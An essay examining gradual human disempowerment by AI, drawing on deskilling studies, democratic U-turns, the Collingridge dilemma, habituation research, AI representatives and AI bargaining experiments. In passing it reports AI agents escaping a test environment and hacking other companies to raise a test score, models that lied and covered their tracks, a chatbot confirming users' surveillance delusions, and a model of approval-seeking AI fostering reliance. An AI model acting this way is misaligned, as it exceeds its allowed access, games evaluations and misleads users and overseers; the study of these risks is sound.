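| 10 | 60 | 65 | 82 | 49 |
| 20 | 36 | 106 | 67 | 59 |
| 25 | 28 | 135 | 60 | 66 |

The lines cross when 100(1 − r)<sup>t</sup> = 40(1 + r)<sup>t</sup>, where r is the yearly rate and t is the number of years. At 5% that happens after about 9 years, and at 2% after about 23. Society still has about 63% of its original capacity at either crossing. People would still be voting, striking and running many things themselves, and they might reasonably believe they could turn back whenever they chose.

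The slower process gives people 14 more years, but they benefit only if they act before the lines cross. When they notice the problem may depend on how much damage has already been done, so a slower process may also delay their response and give them no advantage. If people act once capacity has fallen by a fifth, they start after about 4 years in the fast case and 11 in the slow one. Both are early enough, and the slow case leaves more time for the repair. But if they act only after capacity has fallen by two-fifths, they start in year 10 in the fast case and year 25 in the slow one, and both are too late.

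Partial measures can still help, because slowing the trends keeps open the option of reversing them later. If people slow both trends from 5% to 2% after five years, the lines cross after about 15 years instead of 9.

The example also assumes that both trends continue indefinitely, which is the assumption a sceptic should challenge. Capacity might level off at 70 because some people always keep practising, or the required effort might stop rising once AI has spread everywhere. In either case, the required effort might never exceed capacity. So it matters whether each kind of loss continues and whether it responds to intervention.

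### Do lost skills come back?

Skills are the easiest part of correction capacity to study, and most of the evidence comes from medicine. The best-known result comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors did without AI after they had got used to it.

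*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. Researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the procedures before and 22.4% after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

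That is a large drop in a short time, but lost skill may not explain all of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Two related measures, adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse at looking. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal that doesn't show a lasting loss.

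A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing whether the loss lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
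|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI use ended than before it began. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

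This is encouraging, but the trial didn't measure unaided performance during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether the doctors lost any skill and then regained it. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to get worse. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest decline.

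A direct test of recovery has to come from outside AI. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification a year earlier and had barely practised since. The students had to sew up a slit in a silicone tube 6 millimetres wide. Their median time had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes and their errors from 42 to 56. After a break of about five minutes they tried again, and were as fast as they had been at the end of the course. Their quality scores improved but remained below the old level, and they still made slightly more errors than they had at the end of the course.

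So in a year without practice, these students lost a good part of what they had learned, and they regained much of it in one attempt. Some of the apparent loss may have come from the lack of a warm-up, which they had been given a year earlier. Schildt and colleagues also caution that the task was fairly easy and that novices may not lose skills in the same way as experienced surgeons. But the result fits the view in *AI as Teammate* (2026), an analysis of medical training, that of AI's harms to learners, deskilling is in principle the simplest to repair, because the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced.

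The remedy works less well for people who never had the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which AI does the work a beginner would have learned from. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They can't recover an ability they didn't acquire, so they would need to be taught it from the beginning.

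AI help may also make people less willing to put in effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, which fixed a flaw in the first, some participants worked on fractions with an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the remaining problems, against 77% for people who had never had it. The 61% who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved only 65% and skipped more problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect differences in the people themselves. The researchers measured the effects within minutes, so the results can't show whether they would have worn off by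 the next day.

These studies suggest that people who once had a skill are unlikely to lose it permanently if they get the chance to practise. A loss that continues across generations could be much harder to reverse. If hospitals stopped training doctors to work without AI, the ones who could still do so would retire over the following thirty or forty years, leaving few people to teach others. Books, recordings and AI tutors would help, but most doctors would be learning to work without AI for the first time.

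It is also unclear how far this applies to the skills needed to take back control of an economy. Looking for polyps is a narrow task with quick feedback, whereas knowing when to overrule a ministry's AI on pensions policy takes judgement that people learn over many years from experienced colleagues. A study of airline pilots by Casner and Schooler, which Park and colleagues use in their model, gives some reason to worry about this difference. After long use of automation, the pilots could still fly by hand quite well, but 38% failed basic tests of whether they understood the aircraft's situation. People who want to supervise or replace AI would need that kind of understanding more than manual skill.

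### Dependence and the cost of going first

A society might have plenty of capable people and still be unable to use them. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) explains why organisations keep sending work to whichever system already does most of it. In their model, how attractive a system is depends on its quality relative to its cost and on how well it fits with everything around it. The fit improves with use because people design their databases, forms and working habits around the system they have.

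Suppose a tax office compares an AI system with a team of retrained human inspectors. The inspectors now score 6 on value for money, and the AI scores 5. But the AI gets another 3 points because the office's forms and databases were all designed for it, so the office keeps the AI. The inspectors would have to score above 8 to win the work back, and they can't easily improve while the AI is doing it. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on earlier choices as well as on which option is better now.

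Shu and Wei argue from a formal model and present no data on how large the advantage is in practice. Path dependence can also be overcome. Swedes had driven on the left for generations until 1967, when the country switched to the right on a single day. The change was expensive and took years to prepare, but the government had the power to order it, and every driver had to switch at the same time.

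Getting everyone to switch at once would be much harder with AI. An insurer that brings back human claims assessors has to pay their wages, and its customers wait longer for their money. If its competitors don't follow, it loses business, and its managers may conclude that the experiment failed. The insurer's disadvantage also grows as AI gets cheaper and better, which is one reason the required effort in the example above might keep rising.

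Within one country, a law can remove this penalty by applying to all insurers. Governments already do this with safety rules that no company would adopt alone. This is harder between countries, because a state that gave up AI in its factories or army would have to trust its rivals to do the same. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity as a whole has no defined authority and no explicit goals. Humanity loses control through many local decisions to delegate, each of which may be sensible, and no world government exists that could reverse them.

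Reversing this kind of lock-in would be disruptive but not impossible, and people can accept disruption in an emergency that they would reject in normal times. In 2020, governments closed much of the world economy within weeks. If people became frightened enough of losing control, they might accept slower services and higher prices for years. But this works only if the emergency is obvious and institutions can still function without AI while they change over. A hospital can get through a month of disruption if it has kept its paper procedures and enough trained staff. Without them, switching the AI off would put patients at risk, so even people who want a reversal would have a good reason to delay it.

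Some decisions can't be undone. Shu and Wei give the use of military force and the release of computer code that spreads by itself as examples of decisions that are very hard to reverse. Handing more decisions to AI creates more opportunities for such a mistake, even if each mistake is very unlikely. If every action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss in a million actions is about 63%. This calculation assumes that the actions are independent and that nobody makes them safer with experience, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate its size.

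### Countries that turned back

Bargaining power is harder to study than skill, because no society has yet lost it to AI. The nearest evidence comes from countries where leaders weakened courts, elections and the press, and citizens lost political influence but later regained it. This erosion is often gradual and legal, and people argue about whether it is happening, so it is a better analogy for gradual disempowerment than a military coup.

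V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores how democratic countries have been from well before 1900 to the present. Using its data, *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) identifies 102 "U-turns" between 1900 and 2023, in which a country became more autocratic and soon afterwards more democratic again. About half of all shifts towards autocracy turned into U-turns, and over the last 30 years the share was 73%. In 90% of the U-turns, democracy returned to its earlier level or rose above it.

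These figures support Davidson's expectation that people can correct a slow loss of control after it has begun. Gradual erosion usually wasn't permanent, and many citizens, judges and opposition parties managed to respond while it was happening.

In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, however, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) argue that many of these recoveries do not last. The two findings are compatible, since a country can regain its old score and lose it again a few years later. A temporary recovery shows that the earlier loss was not permanent, but not that people are back in control, particularly if whatever caused the erosion is still there. The same could happen with AI. A government might force companies to rehire people after a scandal, but the companies would face the same pressure to replace them once the public had lost interest.

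The analogy fails at an important point, because the governments in V-Dem's data still needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need gave citizens leverage, which gradual disempowerment would remove. A general strike would do little harm to an economy run by machines, and a machine army that obeys its owner would not refuse to fire on protesters, as soldiers with relatives in the crowd might.

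Eroding democracies had other advantages. Some U-turns involved international intervention, but if AI weakened people's influence in most countries at about the same time, there might be few outsiders still free to intervene. An autocrat's death can also give the opposition an opening, whereas a network of companies and agencies that runs on AI has no single leader whose death would make much difference.

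These differences matter more the further automation has gone. A government that had automated its call centres and tax returns, but still needed nurses, soldiers and engineers, would be much like those V-Dem has studied. Its citizens would have a fair chance of forcing a change. The record offers little guidance about a government that needed none of these people.

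## Would people notice in time and respond?

People can reverse a loss of influence only if they notice it while they still have the power to act. Davidson expects them to notice in time. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences gives the most detailed support for this view in *Why do we need social singularity?*, where he argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a new technology threatens them.

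Jedlička finds only positive feedback in the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. In positive feedback, each change encourages more of the same, as when job losses leave workers too weak to prevent further ones. Real societies also have negative feedback, in which a change triggers responses that counteract it. For example, job losses can lead to strikes, which can lead to laws that slow automation.

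### Conflict, protest and backlash

Several mechanisms could produce this kind of correction. One is that people act on what they think is happening, even when they are wrong. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, if a company lays off staff because of its own bad decisions but the public blames AI, the layoffs will still feed opposition to AI. So people may not need to understand gradual disempowerment accurately in order to resist it. But people who had lost influence to AI might also wrongly blame foreigners or an unpopular politician.

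Shared beliefs can then turn into organised action. English textile workers called Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt its training data. Jedlička thinks today's workers may be better placed to organise than earlier ones, because many of those under threat are highly skilled professionals.

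Resistance can start in private life too. According to reactance theory, people who feel that something is taking away a freedom they value want to get it back. An AI carer that watched people closely and told them how to behave might provoke this reaction. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so people are less likely to lose influence everywhere at once.

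All of this could happen before AI can replace most people. Jedlička calls such a response a "social singularity", a break in the course of society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. A forecast of disempowerment could then turn out to be wrong because people who believed it acted to prevent the disempowerment.

These mechanisms make it hard to believe that a whole society would become disempowered without resisting. But some of them could speed the process up. Jedlička expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, to organise against restrictions. People may also grow attached to AI. In one study he cites, children formed strong bonds with robots within days, although the robots couldn't speak.

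As Jedlička acknowledges, Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether resistance would succeed.

### Stopping the process or changing its course

The Luddites did not stop the textile industry from mechanising. Over the following century or so, later movements won British workers trade union rights, factory laws and the vote, which changed who benefited from the machines.

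Protests might be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, depending on what the protesters win. Suppose displaced workers protest until the government promises everyone a generous income. The protests would probably end and the workers would live well, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. If they had instead won a law that kept human officials in charge of courts and ministries, they might have less money but more influence. Protesters usually demand a remedy for the harm they feel most, and people are likely to feel the loss of a wage more than the loss of influence over the state. A successful protest could therefore make people more comfortable without slowing their disempowerment.

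Jedlička considers it indeterminate whether resistance would work, and points out that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that does not guarantee they would escape one set by AI more intelligent than they are. His critique is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but a weaker reason to think that people would prevent it.

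### What people responded to in 2026

Recent events give some idea of what prompts people to act. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories fear that automated AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), which is mainly a fear of sudden risk.

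Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several alarming disclosures that came before the statement. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training its own models.

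One of these disclosures, the share of code that Claude writes, describes AI gradually replacing human work. It probably alarmed people because it might lead to AI that builds its own successors. So people can respond to a slow trend if they expect it to end in a sudden event. The signatories may also have had broader motives than the statement's wording suggests. David Krueger, Kulveit's co-author, told Nolan that many of them probably felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with many causes.

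The signatories also had an unusually good view of the danger because they worked where it was developing. Nobody has such a view of gradual disempowerment. A bank's managers can see how much of the bank they have automated, but not the combined effect of a million similar decisions elsewhere.

School bans on AI are better evidence that people can respond to a slow harm. In September 2026, the New York City Mayor's Office announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's public school students. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that children need human connection and have to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". Los Angeles went further and withdrew access from all its students for the school year,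 including those aged 13 and over who had completed the required training (K-12 Dive, 2026).

No single disaster prompted these decisions. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) traces both to parents' concern about technology in schools. *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle with Classroom AI Policy* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that parents and teachers in New York had rallied in July for a two-year moratorium. The decisions also came before the evidence was complete, and the city plans to spend the year studying AI's effects before deciding what to do next.

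People may have responded faster because they remembered an earlier slow harm. Jabari Brisport, a state senator and former teacher, said "we took too long to respond" to social media and smartphones. Alarm about sudden risks seems to have helped too. Jo Anne Simon, a member of the state assembly, cited a report about AI models that lied, cheated and covered their tracks in support of the policy.

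But the bans fall far short of a response to gradual disempowerment. Parents can see what happens to their children's homework, and they have a clear duty to protect their children. Nobody has the same duty to protect voters' influence, or can check on it as easily. New York's policy also lets teachers keep using AI to plan lessons, and it doesn't cover AI in banks or ministries.

Such bans may not last, and they are hard to apply. New York had already blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recalls in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, and lifted that ban within months. Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford, told Klein that a school may no longer be able to switch off generative AI entirely, because it is in presentation software, translation tools and Google's search results. Los Angeles told students not to interact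 with the AI summaries in their search results, but students can't avoid seeing them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a group of parents, thinks the difficulty is a "lazy argument" for not trying, and expects restrictions to push companies into removing the worst features. She may be right about school software, because large districts are important customers for it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

ChatGPT was less than four years old when Lee described AI as hard to separate from everything else. His difficulty is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his 1980 statement of it. People could control a technology while it is new, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly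 and slow".

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the reasoning. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. They usually lack the knowledge early on, and by the time they have it, they can no longer make the changes. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they couldn't foresee the air pollution. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but so much else has developed around cars that changing them means changing many other things too.

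This is a serious problem for the argument for postponing. Davidson is probably right that people will understand gradual disempowerment better later. But if AI becomes harder to remove in the meantime, they may no longer be able to act on that understanding, as in the earlier example where the effort needed overtook society's capacity.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible, and he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling think later writers have undervalued other parts of his advice, such as keeping several options open and relying on many small units instead of a few very large ones. A health service that followed this advice might let some hospitals use AI heavily and others hardly at all. It could then compare their results, and it would still have staff who knew how to work without AI.

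Croy argues that this advice has a weakness, because keeping a decision easy to correct costs money and nobody can say how much to spend if the harms can't be predicted. He also thinks the dilemma exaggerates people's ignorance, since their ability to predict varies. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. When little is known, Croy recommends developing a variety of options and making sure some are easy to reverse.

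Gradual disempowerment seems to be partly understood. Nobody can say how fast it would happen, or whether it would happen at all, but researchers have described the mechanisms in some detail, which is more than anyone had done for the social effects of cars by 1908.

### Lead, asbestos and the ozone layer

History suggests that people often know about a harm and still don't act, whereas the dilemma assumes that they don't act early because they don't yet know. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898 and a similar one about CFCs, the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, to 1974. The table compares these dates, and those for leaded petrol, with what governments did later.

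| Harm | Early warning | First major action | Ban or phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931, British rules on factory dust | 1999 in Britain, 2005 across the EU |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1970s, start of the phase-out | 1998 to 2005 in Europe |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 1996 in developed countries |

Governments took about a century to ban asbestos, because the 1931 rules had only a limited effect. They took about 50 years to start removing lead from petrol, and 13 years to agree a treaty on CFCs.

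Leaded petrol is the most troubling case for anyone who expects people to respond once they can see a danger. People had known since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system. In 1924, about 15 workers who made leaded petrol ended up in straitjackets, according to slides by the CCCEP (2015), a British climate policy research centre. The next year, at a one-day hearing in the United States, many experts warned that lead in petrol would probably harm people's health, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Companies still sold leaded petrol around the world for decades.

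The European Environment Agency suggests that such delays arise in part because the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, and it is clear who has to pay them, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, come later and fall on many people. PreventionWeb, summarising the agency's second volume of case studies, also reports that some companies concealed or ignored evidence of danger and that some scientists played down the risks, at times under pressure from vested interests.

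The same imbalance would arise with AI. A company that keeps its human staff bears the cost itself, while the benefit, slightly more bargaining power for the public, is spread across the whole country.

Governments acted faster on CFCs partly because scientists could measure the damage, fairly few companies made the chemicals, and those companies could develop substitutes. In 1985, scientists also reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which gave a slow problem a dramatic image. Gradual disempowerment is similar only in that a few companies build the most capable AI. There is no agreed way to measure the damage, and the obvious substitute for AI is human labour, which may cost far more.

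The fourteen cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* can't show how often people respond in time, because they all come from well-known hazards whose effects people now understand. A harm that people stopped early is less likely to become well known, so the selection makes society look slower to respond than it is. The selection also leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet, and so overstates how observant society is. Five cases in the second volume also illustrate the benefits of a quick response.

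In all three cases in the table, people kept the means to act. Asbestos didn't take away anyone's vote, and although lead damages the brain, more than enough people were still able to study the problem and ban the product. Many people died because of the delays, but bans remained possible. With gradual disempowerment, a fifty-year delay might leave people unable to respond.

### How people perceive gradual change

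People may also react less to a change simply because it is gradual. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) tested a version of this idea with graphs. The researchers say in *Informing the Boiling Frog* that a lake in Princeton, New Jersey, partly inspired the study. The town had escaped dramatic floods and fires, but its lake had gone several years without freezing, and long-term residents missed the skating.

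The main experiments had 799 participants. Some saw a graph of winter temperatures in a fictional town, and others saw a record of whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the two trends equally strong. People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, by 0.4 standard deviations on average. A randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures.

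In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to think they had seen a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely about when it had happened. The data contained no sudden shift, which suggests that the yes-or-no format got people's attention partly by creating an illusion.

This is fairly good evidence that the same trend can look more or less serious depending on how it is shown. It is weaker evidence that people would fail to respond to gradual change, because the researchers didn't test whether anyone took action. Gradual change may also be harder to notice in real life than in the experiment, where people could see decades at a glance on a graph. Someone living through the change has to compare this winter with memories of earlier ones, and may reset their idea of "normal" every few years.

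Gradual disempowerment currently has few yes-or-no indicators, but people could create some. For example, a government could record each year whether its pensions ministry was able to work for a week without AI. A change from yes to no would be easier to report and debate than a small fall in human influence.

*Why People Fail to Notice Horrors Around Them* (Sharot and Sunstein, 2024) attributes this failure to habituation, the brain's tendency to respond less to things that stay the same or change slowly. In an experiment in Sharot's laboratory, volunteers could lie repeatedly to gain money at someone else's expense. Parts of the brain that signal emotion reacted strongly to the first lies and more weakly to later ones, while the lies grew bigger. Sharot and Sunstein see something similar in Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers followed orders to give another person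 what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks, and doubt that so many would have obeyed if the strongest shock had come first.

The lying experiment is about how people react to their own behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how voters react to changes in government. The interpretation of Milgram is a plausible guess. Sharot and Sunstein don't think habituation is inevitable. They describe "dishabituation entrepreneurs", people such as Rosa Parks who refuse to get used to a wrong and make others see it again. These people have often suffered the wrong themselves, so with AI they might be the first workers to lose their jobs, or citizens who couldn't get a human official to hear their appeal.

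Sharot and Sunstein also recommend experiencing other countries, because it can make people's own circumstances look strange again. This makes the differences Jedlička expects between countries more valuable. If France automated its courts and Germany did not, people could compare the two, but if both automated theirs in the same decade, people would have to rely on their memories.

### Whether users notice

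Unlike workers who lose their jobs, people who hand over their decisions to an AI may not know that anything has happened to them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who starts asking an AI for directions. The AI is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The driver's goals are the same as before, and the change never felt like a loss.

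In Oberman's model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. It changes from one round of advice to the next according to

ε<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − δ)ε<sub>t</sub> + η(1 − ε<sub>t</sub>)

where η measures how much a message increases reliance and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. Suppose that η is 0.05 and δ is 0.02, and the person starts with no reliance at all. The share rises to 5% after one round, 37% after 10 rounds and 63% after 30, and eventually levels off at about 71%. No single round adds more than 5 percentage points, so there is no obvious moment to object.

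Oberman proves that an AI rewarded by the user's approval in each round can do best by encouraging reliance, provided the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy includes encouraging reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A safety test using only short sessions would miss the problem. The model is deliberately simple and contains no data about real people. It also leaves out users who learn from the advice and then make their own plans, which is a common and healthy way to use advice.

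*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides data on whether real users approve of conversations that could harm them. The study covered 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Duvenaud and Douglas, took part in the research. To protect privacy, the team had AI models check whether the conversations might lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

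Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. In some of the cases studied, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the victims of organised surveillance. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three dangers, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

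The researchers found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. For example, some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret something never tell the chatbot.

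Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk of any of the three dangers got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, and the signs of this often included regret. So the ratings mostly revealed harm that users had already recognised.

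Risky conversations also became more common in the rated sample, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers don't know why. More vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A shift towards riskier subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

A high rating doesn't prove that the user wanted to be misled. Someone in distress may have been grateful for comfort, and each rating covers a whole conversation, including any useful parts. The study measured effects on individuals rather than on society, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two. Teams of humans and AI may outcompete people who work alone, and if the humans in those teams defer to the AI, more of society's important work could drift away from human values.

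Ratings matter beyond the individual user because AI companies train their systems partly on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, on 360 artificial conversations designed to provoke disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. This is better than selecting by raw ratings, which might have encouraged such answers, but it would not have corrected the problem. The team found the harm because they could search users' conversations, which people outside an AI company usually can't do.

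## Could later AI systems solve the problem for us?

People may be slow to notice that they are losing influence, but many who doubt that gradual disempowerment is urgent hope AI could detect the loss for them. They argue that if researchers solve alignment, everyone can have an expert adviser that warns them of the danger and helps them avoid it. Most work on slow risks could then wait, because later AI would do it better than researchers can today.

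### What an AI representative would do

Greenblatt offers the most concrete version of this hope in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. His proposal, an AI representative for everyone, works like this:

1. People get their representatives early, before they have lost much influence. The representatives are competitive, meaning roughly as capable as the AI other people and organisations use.
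2. Each representative invests its owner's money as well as anyone else's AI would, so that the owner doesn't fall behind when wages disappear.
3. It warns of losses of control. For example, it might tell a shareholder that a company no longer answers to its owners, or tell voters that they are about to lose control of a democracy.
4. It helps people use the power they still have, by advising them and by acting on their instructions. It also points out when they seem to be making a mistake by their own standards.

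Greenblatt thinks it is hard to work out how to keep a whole civilisation on people's side, but that representatives could study the question later, using money pooled by many people.

The investment step relies on an idea that AI safety researchers call strategy-stealing. An AI loyal to one person could copy whatever an AI with no loyalty to humans could do to gain money and power, and then let that person decide how to use the proceeds. Suppose two companies give their AI equal freedom to run the business, but only one keeps its human owners in charge of the profits. That company is at almost no disadvantage, so competition alone need not force its owners to give up control.

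The proposal would not save people's jobs. Greenblatt is sceptical of efforts to keep people economically useful by pairing them with AI, and expects people to rely on the wealth, votes and legal rights they already have. The proposal therefore works only if these remain effective when nobody needs human labour.

### Stronger AI on the other side

Kulveit replied in June 2025 with *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He agrees that representatives would help, and his earlier paper with colleagues recommended developing them. But he points out that corporations and states pursue goals too. Purely for illustration, he supposes that humans have about 60% of the world's agency, and corporations and states 20% each. Anyone who expects only individuals to get AI representatives has to explain why such rich organisations would go without. If everyone gets them, the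 organisations can pay for much stronger ones.

Large companies already have better lawyers than most people who sue them, but they rely on human thinking, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit them. Kulveit expects this to become less likely when the individual has a cheap AI and the corporation has the best one it can buy. A commenter on Greenblatt's proposal similarly worried that a government running tens of thousands of copies of a better model could persuade a citizen's representative to agree with it.

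Kulveit also expects organisations to coordinate better than individuals. A corporation now has to divide its thinking among many employees, who forget things, wait for each other and pursue their own careers. Its AI systems could share all their information and work towards one goal. AI systems representing individuals would each serve a different person and might struggle to agree.

A calculation with invented growth rates shows how people could gain power and still lose influence. Suppose the individuals' 60% grows by 5% a year in absolute terms, and the 40% that belongs to corporations and states grows by 10%. After 20 years, individuals are more than two and a half times as powerful as they were, but their share has fallen from 60% to about 37%. After 50 years it is about 13%, even though each person would have seen their own AI get better every year.

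One commenter asked Kulveit why companies would do things that were catastrophic for their own shareholders. Shareholders with capable representatives could indeed see trouble coming and vote against it, but this protects people in proportion to the shares they own, and most people own few. Another commenter thought that representatives of people with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so corporations wouldn't have all the advantage. That seems plausible for tenants in one building, who mostly want the same things, but less plausible for a whole electorate.

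A third suggestion was a kind of parliament in which the government runs an equally powerful AI for each citizen and the AIs debate under fixed rules. This would remove the gap in strength, but people would have to trust the government that ran it. Kulveit also thinks people need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. He accuses other specialists of relying on the state to rescue people from the economy, but his objection is that someone has to keep the state serving people's interests, and representatives won't do that automatically.

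Even a loyal assistant can harm people it doesn't serve. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated simple grid worlds in which an AI helped one user while a bystander shared the space. The AI reduced the bystander's ability to act in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending largely on its objective and abilities. If everyone had such an assistant, each person would also be a bystander to other people's assistants.

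### Experiments on unequal bargaining

Kulveit's research group tried to study how AIs of different strength negotiate, but had to scale the work down to almost nothing for lack of funding. Others have since run such experiments. The most realistic is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude models traded the real belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person got a $100 budget. Their AI agents then advertised and haggled without consulting them again.

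The team ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. In these mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals on average. When Opus sold an item in one mixed market and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. As a buyer, Opus paid about $2.45 less per item. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

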